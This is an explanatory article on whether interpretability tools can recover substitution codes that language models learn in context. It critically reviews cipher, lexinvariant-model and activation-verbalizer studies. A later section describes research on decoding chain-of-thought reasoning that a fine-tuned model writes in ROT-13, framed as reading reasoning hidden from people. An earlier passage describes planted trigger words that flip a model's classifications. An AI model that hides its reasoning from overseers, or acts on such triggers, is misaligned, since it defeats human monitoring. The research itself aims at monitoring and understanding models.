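# Whether interpretability methods can recover codes a language model learns in context

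## What it means to recover a code from inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Interpretability research studies what information the network's internal numbers carry and how much of that information affects the prediction. Researchers have several methods for reading those numbers, but on ordinary text they have no list of right answers to check any of the readings against. An invented code makes checking possible because whoever made up the code knows what a correct reading would be.

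Take a very small one:

> dax = red, wug = blue, fep = green, wug =

A capable model continues with "blue". It takes this pairing from the prompt, since its training data did not teach it the pairing and its weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed while it reads. Researchers call this in-context learning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) notes that some use the term for performing a task from a few examples, and others for the general fall in prediction error as a text gets longer. Work on codes is about tasks learned from examples.

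Recovering a code from inside the model can mean finding the key (the full list of pairs), the plaintext behind one code word, or the procedure the model uses to get from the code word to the plaintext. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) write a code as a function $c$ from the vocabulary to itself. If $c$ turns "blue" into "wug", then the key is the whole of $c$, the plaintext is a single value of the inverse, $c^{-1}(\text{wug})$, and the procedure is whatever computation in the model produces that value.

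A cipher that moves each letter three places along the alphabet has a key that can be written as a table of 26 pairs or as the number three, and a model could decode with either. The dax code has no underlying rule, so looking up pairs in the prompt is about the only procedure available. But the model can look up the partner of "wug" when needed without ever assembling the full list of pairs. A search of its activations for a complete key would then fail, even though the model answers every query correctly.

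### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose workings Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, set out as a running sum. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words (an invented word like "dax" may well fall into two). It gives each token a vector, often several thousand numbers long, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer adds something to each vector:

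$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

A token's activation at layer $\ell$ is its vector after that layer, and $h'_\ell$ is the sum after attention has added its output. Attention moves information from one position to another, while the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an output matrix $W_U$ to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to output it next.

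Attention consists of many heads working in parallel. From every activation a head computes a query, a key vector and a value. (The name is unlucky: a key vector has nothing to do with the key of a code.) The head compares the query at position $t$ with the key vectors at other positions $t'$ and converts the results into weights that add up to one:

$$A_{t,t'} = \mathrm{softmax}_{t'}\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

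Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The head adds up the values according to these weights and writes the result into the activation at $t$. In models that predict the next token, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. So the activation at the first "wug" in the dax prompt cannot contain "blue", which comes later in the prompt. Anyone looking for the plaintext has to check the last "wug" or the equals sign after it.

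### How two heads complete a pair

Without the equals signs, the prompt reads "dax red wug blue fep green wug". Two attention heads in different layers are enough to produce "blue".

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it. The activation at "blue" now carries a mark that "wug" came just before.
2. In a later layer, an induction head computes a query from the final "wug". That query matches the key vector at "blue", because the key vector reflects the mark.
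3. The induction head copies "blue" from there to the final position and so raises its logit.

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two behaviors on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and it raises that token's logit (copying). Because this rule works for any pair of tokens, it suits a code the model has not seen before. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that the mechanism is also useful in ordinary prose, with the example of a text about Michael Jordan in which it completes a later "Michael" with "Jordan" rather than another Michael's surname.

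*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a minimal version of this circuit in a transformer with two attention layers, one head in each and no MLPs. The model was trained to predict the label of a query item from earlier item-label pairs, which is essentially the dax task. One layer is not enough because, until a head has copied the first "wug" into the position of "blue", the activations at "blue" and at the final "wug" share no information that another head could match.

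Even for a toy code, putting the equals signs back makes the problem harder and changes the procedure needed to solve it. The last token is now "=", which has already occurred three times, before three different colors. A head that matched only the current token could not choose between them, so it also has to match the word before it. Olsson and colleagues' definition allows this because it includes the current "and/or recent" tokens, and one extra copying step in an earlier layer would supply the missing information.

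It is less certain how much of this carries over to large models. Olsson and colleagues claim strong causal evidence for small models made only of attention layers, but mainly correlational evidence for large ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later tested this causally by setting the output of all induction heads to zero. Models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then predicted synthetic sequences at chance level, and a model of 3 billion did much worse than before but still beat chance. Switching off an equal number of other, randomly chosen heads had little or no effect. This is good evidence that these models need induction heads to predict such sequences well, though the largest model's above-chance performance suggests that other components can do some of the same work.

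If a model solves the dax prompt this way, the key is scattered across the prompt, with one pair recorded at each color word. The plaintext reaches the final position only in the layer where the induction head operates, so a search of that position in earlier layers should not find it.

### Reading an activation

The cheapest tool is the logit lens. One takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the output step to it, as if the remaining layers added nothing:

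$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$$

The norm rescales the vector as the model does before its real output. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer published on the Hugging Face site, works through an example with Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". At the lower layers shown, the lens gives weak completions such as "been" and "not". From about layer 26 on, "spider" and "legs" appear, and "eight" follows at layer 29. "Spider" is interesting because it is needed to reach the answer but does not appear in the model's output.

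The logit lens errs mostly in early layers, where activations are not yet in the format that the output matrix can decode and the result can be gibberish. A variant called the tuned lens trains a correction for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final prediction more closely. This is a drawback for work on codes, because a plaintext is often an intermediate step, and Barez and colleagues report that the tuned lens skips such steps more than the plain one does. Where the plaintext is itself the next token, as in the dax prompt, reading "blue" from a late layer adds little to what the model's output will show. The logit lens is more informative when it reveals plaintext that the model does not have to print, such as a word in the middle of a coded film review when the required output is "positive".

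A probe is a small classifier. The researcher runs the model on many prompts, records the activation at one layer and position, labels each activation with the quantity of interest, and fits

$$\hat y = g(W h_\ell + b)$$

where $g$ converts the result into probabilities. Good predictions on new prompts show that the activation contains the information in a form that a linear map can reach. The typical error is to credit the model with work that the probe has done. Suppose every prompt uses the same key. The activation at "wug" certainly reveals that the word is "wug", and the probe has thousands of examples in which "wug" has the label "blue". It can memorize the code, and it would then score perfectly on a model that had decoded nothing. Drawing a new key for every prompt removes this shortcut. Barez and colleagues also recommend a check due to Hewitt and Liang, the control task, in which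 one trains the same probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. They call the difference selectivity.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. Its encoder $E$ turns an activation into a much longer vector $z$ in which only a few entries differ from zero, and its decoder $D$ rebuilds the activation from those entries. Training minimizes the average of

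$$\lVert h_\ell - D(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert z\rVert_1, \qquad z = E(h_\ell)$$

The squared term penalizes bad reconstruction, the other term penalizes using too many entries, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Each entry corresponds to a direction in activation space, called a feature. Researchers usually name a feature after the passages in which it is most active, but these names can mislead. Barez and colleagues describe feature absorption, in which a feature for "starts with S" does not activate on the word "short" because a more specific feature for "short" activates instead. They also note that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features.

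Codes pose a further problem because an SAE trained beforehand on ordinary text had no examples from which to learn an entry for "wug means blue". The most we can reasonably hope for is that an existing entry for blue becomes active at "wug". A standard SAE also treats each token's activation as independent of the others, which is an awkward assumption when the code builds up over a long prompt.

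Patchscopes uses a language model as the decoder. A researcher runs the model on the source prompt and saves the activation at, say, the final "wug". The researcher then runs the model on a second prompt that leads it to repeat a word, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", and replaces the activation at the question mark with the saved one. If the model prints "blue", the saved activation held the plaintext. If it prints "wug", the activation held the code word's identity and may also have held the plaintext. According to Barez and colleagues, the main weakness is that the inserted vector can put the model in a state unlike any that occurred in training, so the output may distort what the vector contained. The decoder can also guess, drawing on what it learned in training instead of the activation. Activation verbalizers, which are language models trained to put activations into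 words, carry the same risk. The Jacobian lens reads an activation by its average effect on later output and needs no such decoder.

### Changing an activation

All of these tools show what someone can extract from an activation, but they don't show whether the model uses it. An activation can contain an inert representation, which is information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses for the task at hand.

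To find out, one has to interfere. Ablation removes a component or direction and measures the change in the model's behavior. Activation patching is more general and replaces the activations of some component $S$ with reference values $\tilde h_S$:

$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ the prompt, and $M$ a measure of the output, for example the logit of "blue" minus the logit of "red". The reference can be zero, an average, or the activation from another prompt. For codes, the natural choice is another prompt, in which "wug" stands for red. The experimenter takes an activation from that prompt and inserts it at the same place in the run where "wug" stands for blue. If the answer changes to "red", the activation carries information the model uses to answer. The location where the swap works is also evidence about the procedure,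 since a swap at the final position can succeed only in layers after the look-up.

One can also delete just the direction $w$ that a probe has found, leaving the rest of the activation alone:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

Unchanged performance after a deletion is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the deleted information. Barez and colleagues warn that the model may hold a second copy or reach the answer by another path. A drop in performance can also mislead, if the deletion damaged something else. The comparison with random heads in the ablation experiment above addresses this problem by showing that the drop came from losing the targeted heads in particular.

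### What counts as a recovery

Each case of a recovered code has to face three questions.

*Does the method beat simply asking the model, or reading the prompt?* The dax prompt prints its key in plain sight. Anyone can read off that "wug" is blue, and anyone can ask the model what "wug" stands for and get an answer in seconds. A method that extracts "blue" from the activations has told nobody anything new about the code. This baseline sounds too obvious to need stating, but published methods have failed it. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, took a set of factual questions that earlier work had used to show that Patchscopes and a trained verbalizer could read activations. They gave the same questions to the same model as plain text, with no access to activations at all. These are the average accuracies over six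 kinds of question:

| Model | Plain text only | Trained verbalizer | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

Patchscopes did badly even though the researchers scored it generously, inserting the activation at every layer in turn and counting a success if any of the outputs contained the answer. Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and on most of the tasks, answers based on that reconstruction came close to the verbalizer's. A method of this kind may only be reading the prompt indirectly.

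Interpretability methods can still be useful for studying codes when the prompt never states the key and the model has to infer it from how the code is used, when the model decodes correctly but cannot report the key when asked, or when the researcher wants to know where and when decoding happens inside the network. A researcher should say which of these cases applies.

Decoding should fail on a control text that has no learnable code. In Fang and colleagues' cipher, every "school" becomes "apple". In their control, each occurrence of "school" becomes a new random draw from the same set of tokens. Both texts look equally scrambled, but only the cipher has a consistent mapping that the model can learn to invert. The difference in the model's accuracy between the two texts therefore estimates how much it learned from the code rather than guessed from the words left intact. The same comparison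 works for activations. If a lens shows "school" as often in the control as in the cipher, it is picking up the surrounding sentence.

The model also needs a control, such as a copy with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the open Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe each feature, then tested how well the description predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, SAEs from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each token, so that even repeated tokens had different inputs. The features from random networks tended to respond to one or a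 few particular tokens. A feature that fires on "wug" is therefore no evidence that a model has decoded the word, since a network that has learned nothing can yield such a feature too.

*Does changing the recovered quantity change the model's answer?* If a direction stands for the plaintext, then replacing "blue" with "red" along that direction should make the model say "red", while the answers for "dax" and "fep" stay put. Barez and colleagues split this demand into necessity (removing the thing destroys the behavior), sufficiency (the thing alone preserves it) and specificity (other behaviors survive). For swaps between two prompts they give a graded score:

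$$\frac{M(\text{patched}) - M(x_1)}{M(x_2) - M(x_1)}$$

A value near one means the inserted activation carried most of the difference between the answers to the two prompts, and a value near zero means it carried almost none. The score can go above one or below zero, and it is useless when the two prompts give nearly the same output.

All three questions are much easier to answer with an invented code than with ordinary text. When an SAE feature seems to stand for irony, the only check is more human judgment about irony. With a code, the experimenter has the key, can count right and wrong readings, and knows the score expected from guessing (one in three, for three equally likely colors). The experimenter can also redraw the key as often as needed, so neither the model nor the probe can rely on memory. Li and colleagues showed the value of invented facts by training biographies of imaginary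 people, including their tastes, into a model's weights. They confirmed that the model had learned the biographies, but Patchscopes and the trained verbalizer both scored zero on all six attributes.

Knowing the key establishes what the code is, but not how the model should represent it. When a method finds no key, either the method missed it or the model never assembled one. The model's behavior helps a little in distinguishing these cases. If the model answers new queries correctly, the information must have reached the output, so a method that finds no trace of the plaintext at the final position, in any layer, has missed something. If the model answers at chance, there may have been nothing to find, so the failure is very weak evidence against the method.

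## Word-substitution ciphers read with the logit lens

Unlike the dax prompt, which gives the key explicitly, the prompts Fang and colleagues used contain only coded texts with correct answers. They have no instructions or list of pairs, so a model can learn what a code word stands for only from seeing it in use. Fang and colleagues report that models answer more accurately when each code word keeps one meaning than when the replacements are random, and that models "can internally decode ciphered inputs". The accuracy result is fairly solid on two of their four datasets. The evidence for internal decoding is much weaker than that wording suggests, mainly because of the position at which they read the activations.

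### The cipher and its control

In the reversible cipher (bijective, in the paper's terms), no two words share a code word, so anyone with the key could restore the original text. For example, the film review "been sent back to the tailor for some major alterations" becomes "been sc Mil Swift the Inch for pen Venezuela Moody", while its label, "negative", stays in English. "Swift" stands for "to" and "Venezuela" for "major" throughout the prompt, including in the final review, which the model has to classify.

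The irreversible cipher is the control with a new random replacement at each occurrence, so it has no key to find.

The shuffle rate $r$ is the share of the eligible vocabulary that the cipher replaces. Fang and colleagues exempt a few tokens, such as the underscore that marks the blank in a fill-in question. At $r = 0$ the text is plain English. Accuracy falls smoothly as $r$ rises, and above about 0.7 the text is so garbled that they regard the task as ill-defined.

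The cipher swaps each token with one of similar frequency. Otherwise "the" might become a token that rarely appeared in training, and a wrong answer could reflect the odd vocabulary more than the code. The researchers also chose examples that share words with the final review, so if the review contains "Venezuela", they looked for examples that contain it too. Random examples gave similar trends but less stable accuracies.

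### Retrieval, learning and the accuracy gap

A model can do well on a sentiment prompt without learning anything from it, because its training data included many reviews and the examples may only indicate which familiar task to perform. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, called this task recognition and distinguished it from task learning, which is learning input-label pairings that were not in the training data. Models achieved a fair amount through recognition alone, but recognition did not improve with larger models or more examples. Task learning appeared as models grew and kept improving with more examples.

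Fang and colleagues say "task retrieval" where Pan and colleagues say "recognition", and they doubt that earlier experiments kept it out. Those experiments swapped the labels for arbitrary letters or numbers but left the reviews in readable English, from which a model could still work out the task. So Fang and colleagues coded the reviews instead. Subtracting one accuracy from the other is meant to remove what a model guesses from the words that survive the coding:

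$$\Delta = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{reversible}) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{irreversible})$$

The mapping is random, so no model can have seen it in training. But Fang and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to separate learning from retrieval perfectly, since any learning draws on some retrieval. Researchers also dispute whether in-context learning is learning at all. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2026) argues that it is in the mathematical sense, but that a full account of it needs experiments.

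Some evidence suggests that task recognition and task learning depend on different attention heads. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, identified recognition heads that move activations into the region associated with the task, and learning heads that rotate them within that region toward the correct label. This suggests a way to check whether the gap $\Delta$ measures learning. If it does, switching off the learning heads should close the gap, while switching off the recognition heads should lower both accuracies.

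### How large the gap is

The gains were clearest on Amazon reviews of beauty products. With 20 examples, Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, classified 64.7% correctly under the irreversible cipher and 72.3% under the reversible one. With 50 examples, accuracy rose to 72.5% and 82.6%. The gap grew from 7.6 to 10.1 points, as expected if the model was learning from the examples.

The other datasets were SST-2 (film reviews), HellaSwag (choose the sensible continuation of a scene from four) and WinoGrande (choose which of two nouns or names fills a blank). Fang and colleagues also ran an instruction-tuned version of the 8B model and the larger Llama 3.1 70B. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, irreversible first and reversible second:

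| Dataset | Shuffle rate | 8B Instruct, 20 examples | 8B Instruct, 50 examples | 70B, 20 examples | 70B, 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.5 | 68.1 → 70.8 | 65.5 → 71.8 | 71.8 → 76.9 | 74.5 → 80.3 |
| Amazon | 0.6 | 79.3 → 82.4 | 80.5 → 86.1 | 77.7 → 82.0 | 82.0 → 85.7 |
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 41.6 → 44.8 | 41.0 → 42.4 | 39.6 → 42.2 | 38.5 → 41.6 |
| WinoGrande | 0.1 | 57.3 → 59.3 | 57.1 → 57.4 | 70.1 → 71.4 | 67.4 → 70.8 |

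Gemma 2 gained nothing on HellaSwag, and neither did OLMo on WinoGrande, so the abstract overstates the result when it describes the gap as small but "consistent across the board". Fang and colleagues tested the gaps of four base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5, OLMo and Gemma 2) for statistical significance at 20 examples. All eight gaps on the review datasets were significant, but on WinoGrande only Llama's was. On HellaSwag, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 29.7% to 31.9%, where guessing among four options would give 25%.

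Some of the reported significance levels are also hard to believe. For the 70B model on HellaSwag with 25 examples, the gap is 0.3 points and the reported p-value is 0.000. On a test set of about 1,000 questions, 0.3 points is a net change of three answers. The researchers used McNemar's test, which counts only the questions that one condition got right and the other got wrong, and a net change of three cannot reach significance on it. Either the test pooled a very large number of runs or the p-value is a mistake. The Amazon gaps are large enough not to depend on these p-values.

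A smaller gap need not mean less learning. On Amazon, with 20 examples, the instruction-tuned 8B model gained 3.1 points and the base model gained 7.6, but the instruction-tuned model already scored 79.3% under the irreversible cipher, compared with 64.7% for the base model. It evidently got more out of the surviving words, so learning the code could add less. $\Delta$ is therefore better for showing that a model learned something than for ranking models by how much they learned.

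The largest model Fang and colleagues tested was the 70B model. The closest test on a newer model used a different kind of code. In *Rashid*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) scrambled the letters of ten languages, from German to Telugu, and presented each to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as an unknown language to translate. They wanted a cipher the model could not undo, and they report that models failed to undo it even with explicit step-by-step instructions. Without further help, the translations were close to worthless. Dictionary entries, example translations and grammatical notes improved translation into English, but only 11.9% of the outputs scored better than the worst possible mark on a scale that counts errors. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may do better. A letter code also breaks words into unfamiliar tokens, so this failure is weak evidence about codes that swap whole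 words. The study did not measure activations.

### One position before the code word

For the internal test, Fang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B and the Amazon reviews.

1. They took the 600 most frequent nouns, verbs and adjectives in the pool of examples, picked 30 at random as originals, and paired each with one of 30 substitutes drawn from the remaining 570.
2. For each original they collected 15 reviews containing it and coded them into a prompt. In the control, a random token from the 570 replaced each occurrence.
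3. They applied the logit lens one position before each code word. If "apple" stands for "school" in "went to apple", they read the activation at "to".
4. They ranked the vocabulary by the lens's scores and compared the original $t$ with its substitute $c(t)$:

$$\text{rank-diff} = \mathrm{rank}(t) - \mathrm{rank}(c(t))$$

The top token has rank 1, so a positive difference means the lens ranks the substitute higher. If "school" ranks 20th and "apple" 5,000th at the first occurrence, the difference is 20 − 5,000 = −4,980. If "school" ranks 300th and "apple" 10th ten reviews later, the difference is 300 − 10 = +290.

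Under the reversible cipher, the difference went from negative to positive in the deeper layers as the code words recurred. The control showed no trend. Fang and colleagues conclude that the model starts to understand the cipher, although elsewhere in the paper they call the trends "promising, albeit weak".

Fang and colleagues were right to rely on deep layers, because the lens is unreliable in early ones. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which applies the lens to models writing in different scripts, uses only the last ten layers and treats the readings as a sign that information is decodable, not as direct evidence of a cause. But deep layers create a different problem for the cipher test, because at the last layer the lens returns the model's next-token prediction. Fang and colleagues' plainest summary, which averages the occurrences in groups of three, comes from that layer, so anyone could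 obtain it from the model's output probabilities without looking at its internals.

They also tried other tools, including Patchscopes, but "found success only with the simplest method, the Logit Lens". Patchscopes could in principle have given much more direct evidence of decoding by printing "school" when given the activation at the code word "apple". It often misses facts that a model demonstrably has, so its failure doesn't show that the plaintext was absent. Without that evidence, though, the claim depends on the rank difference.

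### Whether the model decoded anything

The rank difference measures whether the model expects "apple" where ordinary English would have "school". Decoding starts from "apple" and arrives at "school", so it computes $c^{-1}$, and its result can only appear at "apple" or after it. Fang and colleagues read the activation at a position before "apple", which cannot contain anything the model has computed from that occurrence. What follows analyzes their design and does not report further experiments of theirs.

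Repetition alone could produce the trend. Each prompt contains 15 reviews chosen because they share one original word. By the last measurement under the reversible cipher, the substitute has appeared at least 14 times and the original has not appeared at all. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) repeated "Answer is A" in a prompt to LLaMA-7B, and the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to nearly 1. They then built sentences of random tokens, which had no meaning to decode, keeping two tokens fixed and redrawing the rest each time. Within a few repetitions, the probability rose from about 0 to 0.4 when the fixed tokens were neighbors, and to about 0.2 when they were apart. A single shared token was enough to start the effect.

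The irreversible cipher does not control for this, because it removes the repetition along with the code. If the substitutes for 14 earlier occurrences were each drawn from 570 tokens, the chance that any of them matches the next token is about 2.4%. No model could predict the next token, however well it understood the rest of the text. A flat line in the control is therefore expected under either explanation.

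A better control would use the same 30 substitutes as often as the cipher does, but replace each original word with one chosen at random each time. "Apple" would then be just as frequent without standing for any particular word. A quick check is also possible with the existing data, at positions where a different coded word belongs. If "apple" rises there as much as it does in place of "school", the cause is repetition.

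A recent experiment with a stated code shows how far a prompt can shift these expectations. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) tells a model, for example, that "letter" means "mouse", then has it complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". Averaged over 870 word pairs, the probability of the redefined word (here "letter") rose from 0% to 59%, and that of the ordinary completion (here "mouse") fell from 18% to 2%. The paper interprets this as priming, in which a token in the earlier context changes the probabilities of later ones. Priming can't be the whole explanation, because both words appear in the instruction, and mention alone should have made the ordinary completion more likely too. The redefined word's gain doesn't fully explain the fall either. If all the other words had shrunk in proportion, the ordinary completion would have kept about 7%.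 The model apparently applied the substitution, but from meaning to code word, as in the rank-difference test.

The accuracy gap avoids some of these problems, because merely expecting "apple" doesn't help a model classify a review. But a model can also gain accuracy without decoding. Suppose "terrible" always becomes "Woodward". "Woodward" will then appear mostly in negative reviews, and a model can learn to associate it with the label "negative" without connecting it to "terrible". The irreversible cipher removes this association, so $\Delta$ includes all the accuracy gained from it.

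Models do form such links. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) added a neutral trigger word or sentence to the prompt's examples of one label, then to test reviews with the opposite label. On the SST-2 film reviews, the accuracy of OPT-13B, an open model from 2022, fell from 96% to about 75% with the word and 62% with the sentence. GPT2-large's accuracy on another set of film reviews fell from 63% to 22%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. When only the examples contained the trigger, accuracy mostly changed by less than five points, so disruption to the prompt did not alone explain the drops. Accuracy dropped even when only one of eight examples contained the trigger.

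Tang and colleagues' trigger predicted the label more reliably than most code words do, since most code words occur in both positive and negative reviews. Still, Fang and colleagues picked examples that contain the final review's code words, which gives a model more opportunity to learn links between code words and labels. The gaps are also largest on the two review datasets, as we'd expect if models learn these links. On HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the answer is the number of an option, and no word goes regularly with "(1)". But those datasets also have lower shuffle rates and harder questions, which could explain their smaller gaps. Fang and colleagues suspected that the difficulty was responsible and restricted the cipher to nouns, with mixed results.

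The gap of a few points that remains on HellaSwag is hard to explain by labels, but it might come from repetition within a question. In one item, a man sits at a piano, and the cipher replaces "piano" with "titled". The coded question and two of its four answers then contain "titled", so a model can prefer an answer that mentions the same thing as the question without knowing what the thing is. The irreversible cipher would remove this clue by replacing "piano" with a different word each time.

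Linking "Woodward" to "negative" is still learning. It is a new pairing of an input with a label, which is just what Pan and colleagues meant by task learning. The gap can therefore be sound evidence that models learn from the prompt and leave open whether they decipher it. Different measurements would tell the explanations apart:

| Measurement | If the model responds to repetition | If it links code words to labels | If it decodes |
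|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of "apple" where a different coded word is due | Rises there too | No clear prediction | Stays low |
| Plaintext at or after the code word | Absent | Absent | "School" outranks other originals |
| Answer when a word's labels in the examples contradict its meaning | No clear prediction | Follows the labels | Follows the meaning |

The last row adapts Tang and colleagues' opposing test set to a code. The experimenter would put the code word for "wonderful" only in negative examples, such as reviews of products advertised as wonderful, and then use it in a plainly positive review. The middle row tests decoding most directly, but a positive result would still need a swap to show that the model uses the plaintext. If replacing "wonderful" with "terrible" in the activation at the code word flips the answer, and the same swap in the frequency-matched control does not, the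 case for decoding is strong.

### A code trained into the weights

The logit lens has been more successful with a code that a model learned in training. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) asked whether someone could follow a model's reasoning if the model wrote it in a form that people cannot read. (This is Ching Fang, not Zhouxiang Fang, the first author of the cipher paper.) They used ROT-13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "Paris" becomes "Cnevf".

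The researchers first tried prompting open models to reason in ROT-13, sometimes with the letters spelled out, but this failed even on "What is the capital of Hawaii?", so they turned to fine-tuning. They collected answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, then converted the reasoning to ROT-13 and left the final answers in English. Fine-tuning on 85,500 of these samples produced a model that reasons in ROT-13. It correctly answered 72% of 50 test questions with two intermediate steps, such as the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born. Allowing for small misspellings, its coded reasoning named the right person in 73.5% of cases and the right state in 83.7%.

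At each word of the coded reasoning, Fang and Marks measured how much probability the lens gave to the English word that the model was writing in code. This probability peaked around layer 58 of 80. Unlike the rank difference, it could not have come from the model's output, which was in ROT-13, so the lens was showing plaintext from the model's activations.

They then translated whole passages without using the key. They took the lens's top token at every position, dropped repeats, and had a small language model turn the remaining words into prose. A larger model graded how well the prose matched the true reasoning, from 0 to 10. Readings from layer 58 scored much higher than readings from layer 40. Averaging layers 54 to 62 added little, but keeping only high-confidence tokens helped considerably.

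The small model that turns the word lists into prose can add content of its own, so the lists are better evidence of what was in the activations than the finished paragraphs. In the passage on the first American woman in space, the true reasoning mentions that Sally Ride flew in the 1980s but doesn't give her year of birth. The lens transcript contains the fragment "198", and the translation says she was born in 1951. That year is correct, but it must have come from the small model's training. In another passage, where the reasoning was about the Secretary of State in 2009, the lens produced "Cond" several times and the translation named Condoleezza Rice, but the model under study had written Hillary Clinton.

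A second method supports the same conclusion. For each person or state, Fang and Marks recorded an activation from the name in ordinary English, subtracted activations recorded from random words, and searched for the resulting direction in the coded text. The similarity peaked where the coded text mentioned that person or state, and it differed most from a random comparison around layer 20. Because the directions came from English text, this probe could not have memorized the code. However, neither method included a swap or an ablation, so it is plausible but unproven that the model uses the English representation.

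Fang and Marks note that their setup was favorable. They lightly fine-tuned a model on translations of its own English answers, which probably encouraged it to keep its English representations and add a conversion near the end. A code that emerged from reinforcement learning might not correspond to English at all.

A more basic difference is that the ROT-13 model had 85,500 training samples with one unchanging key, which its weights could store, while the Llama model in the cipher test saw each code word about 15 times in a single prompt. The ROT-13 result therefore shows that the lens can find plaintext when a model computes it as an intermediate step, but leaves open whether a model does so with a code learned in context. Checking this would take little extra work, because Fang and colleagues already had to compute the original word's rank at every layer to get the rank difference. They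 could plot the ranks of the original word, "school", and the code word, "apple", separately for the later occurrences. If "school" came near the top in the middle layers and gave way to "apple" at the end, that would suggest the model represented the original word and then converted it. If "school" stayed low in every layer while "apple" climbed, the model more likely just learned to expect "apple".

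## Recovering a full cipher key from models trained on changing symbols

The model that Fang and colleagues tested had learned in training what "apple" means, and the 15 coded reviews had to compete with that meaning. In *Lexinvariant Language Models*, Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) had earlier built a model with no such learned meanings, because none of its symbols kept a meaning from one text to the next. They recovered the key of a letter cipher from the model's activations with an average precision of 99.6%. But they pieced that key together from many separate readings, so the figure doesn't show that the model ever held the whole key at once.

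### A model with no fixed alphabet

A language model normally learns one starting vector, or embedding, for each token. Huang and colleagues used random vectors instead and drew new ones for every text. Every "e" in a text has the same vector, but in the next text "e" has a different one. The output step uses the same random vectors. Averaged over the random draws, renaming the symbols makes no difference to the probability of a text:

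$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=p(c(x_1),\dots,c(x_n))$$

for every one-to-one code $c$. Huang and colleagues call such a model lexinvariant. It gives "a big banana" the same probability as "e cop cekeke", and all it has to go on is which symbols recur and where.

The main version had 150 million parameters and read up to 512 single characters at a time. At the start of a text it could not distinguish "e" from "q", and its early predictions were far worse than an ordinary model's. By the end it predicted English fairly well. After 511 characters its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next character, was 3.38, compared with 2.00 for the ordinary model.

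### Prediction as decipherment

Suppose $p$ is the true distribution of English text. Someone who knows $p$ but not the code can still predict the next symbol, by averaging over every possible code:

$$p'(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n})=\sum_c p\big(c^{-1}(x_{n+1})\mid c^{-1}(x_{1:n})\big)\,P(c\mid x_{1:n})$$

The first factor is ordinary prediction, applied to the text as code $c$ would decipher it. The second is the probability of $c$ given the text so far. If all codes are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

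$$P(c\mid x_{1:n})=\frac{p(c^{-1}(x_{1:n}))}{\sum_{c'}p(c'^{-1}(x_{1:n}))}$$

so a code gains weight when it turns the text into plausible English.

Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a language that has only two texts, "babbbb" and "ababab", both equally likely. The code either leaves the letters alone or swaps them. After "aba", both codes are possible. If the letters are unchanged, the text is "ababab" and "b" comes next. If they are swapped, the plaintext so far is "bab", the start of "babbbb", and its next letter, "b", is written as "a". The best prediction is therefore half "a" and half "b". If the next letter is "b", undoing the swap would give "baba", which begins neither text, so the swap's weight drops to zero and the letter after it must be "a".

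They also prove that, with high probability, the average difference between $p'$ and $p$ falls below any chosen $\varepsilon$ once the text is about $d/\varepsilon^4$ symbols long, where $d$ is the vocabulary size, ignoring logarithmic factors. The reader can reach this accuracy without identifying the code, because when two plausible codes predict the same next symbol, not knowing which is right doesn't make the prediction worse.

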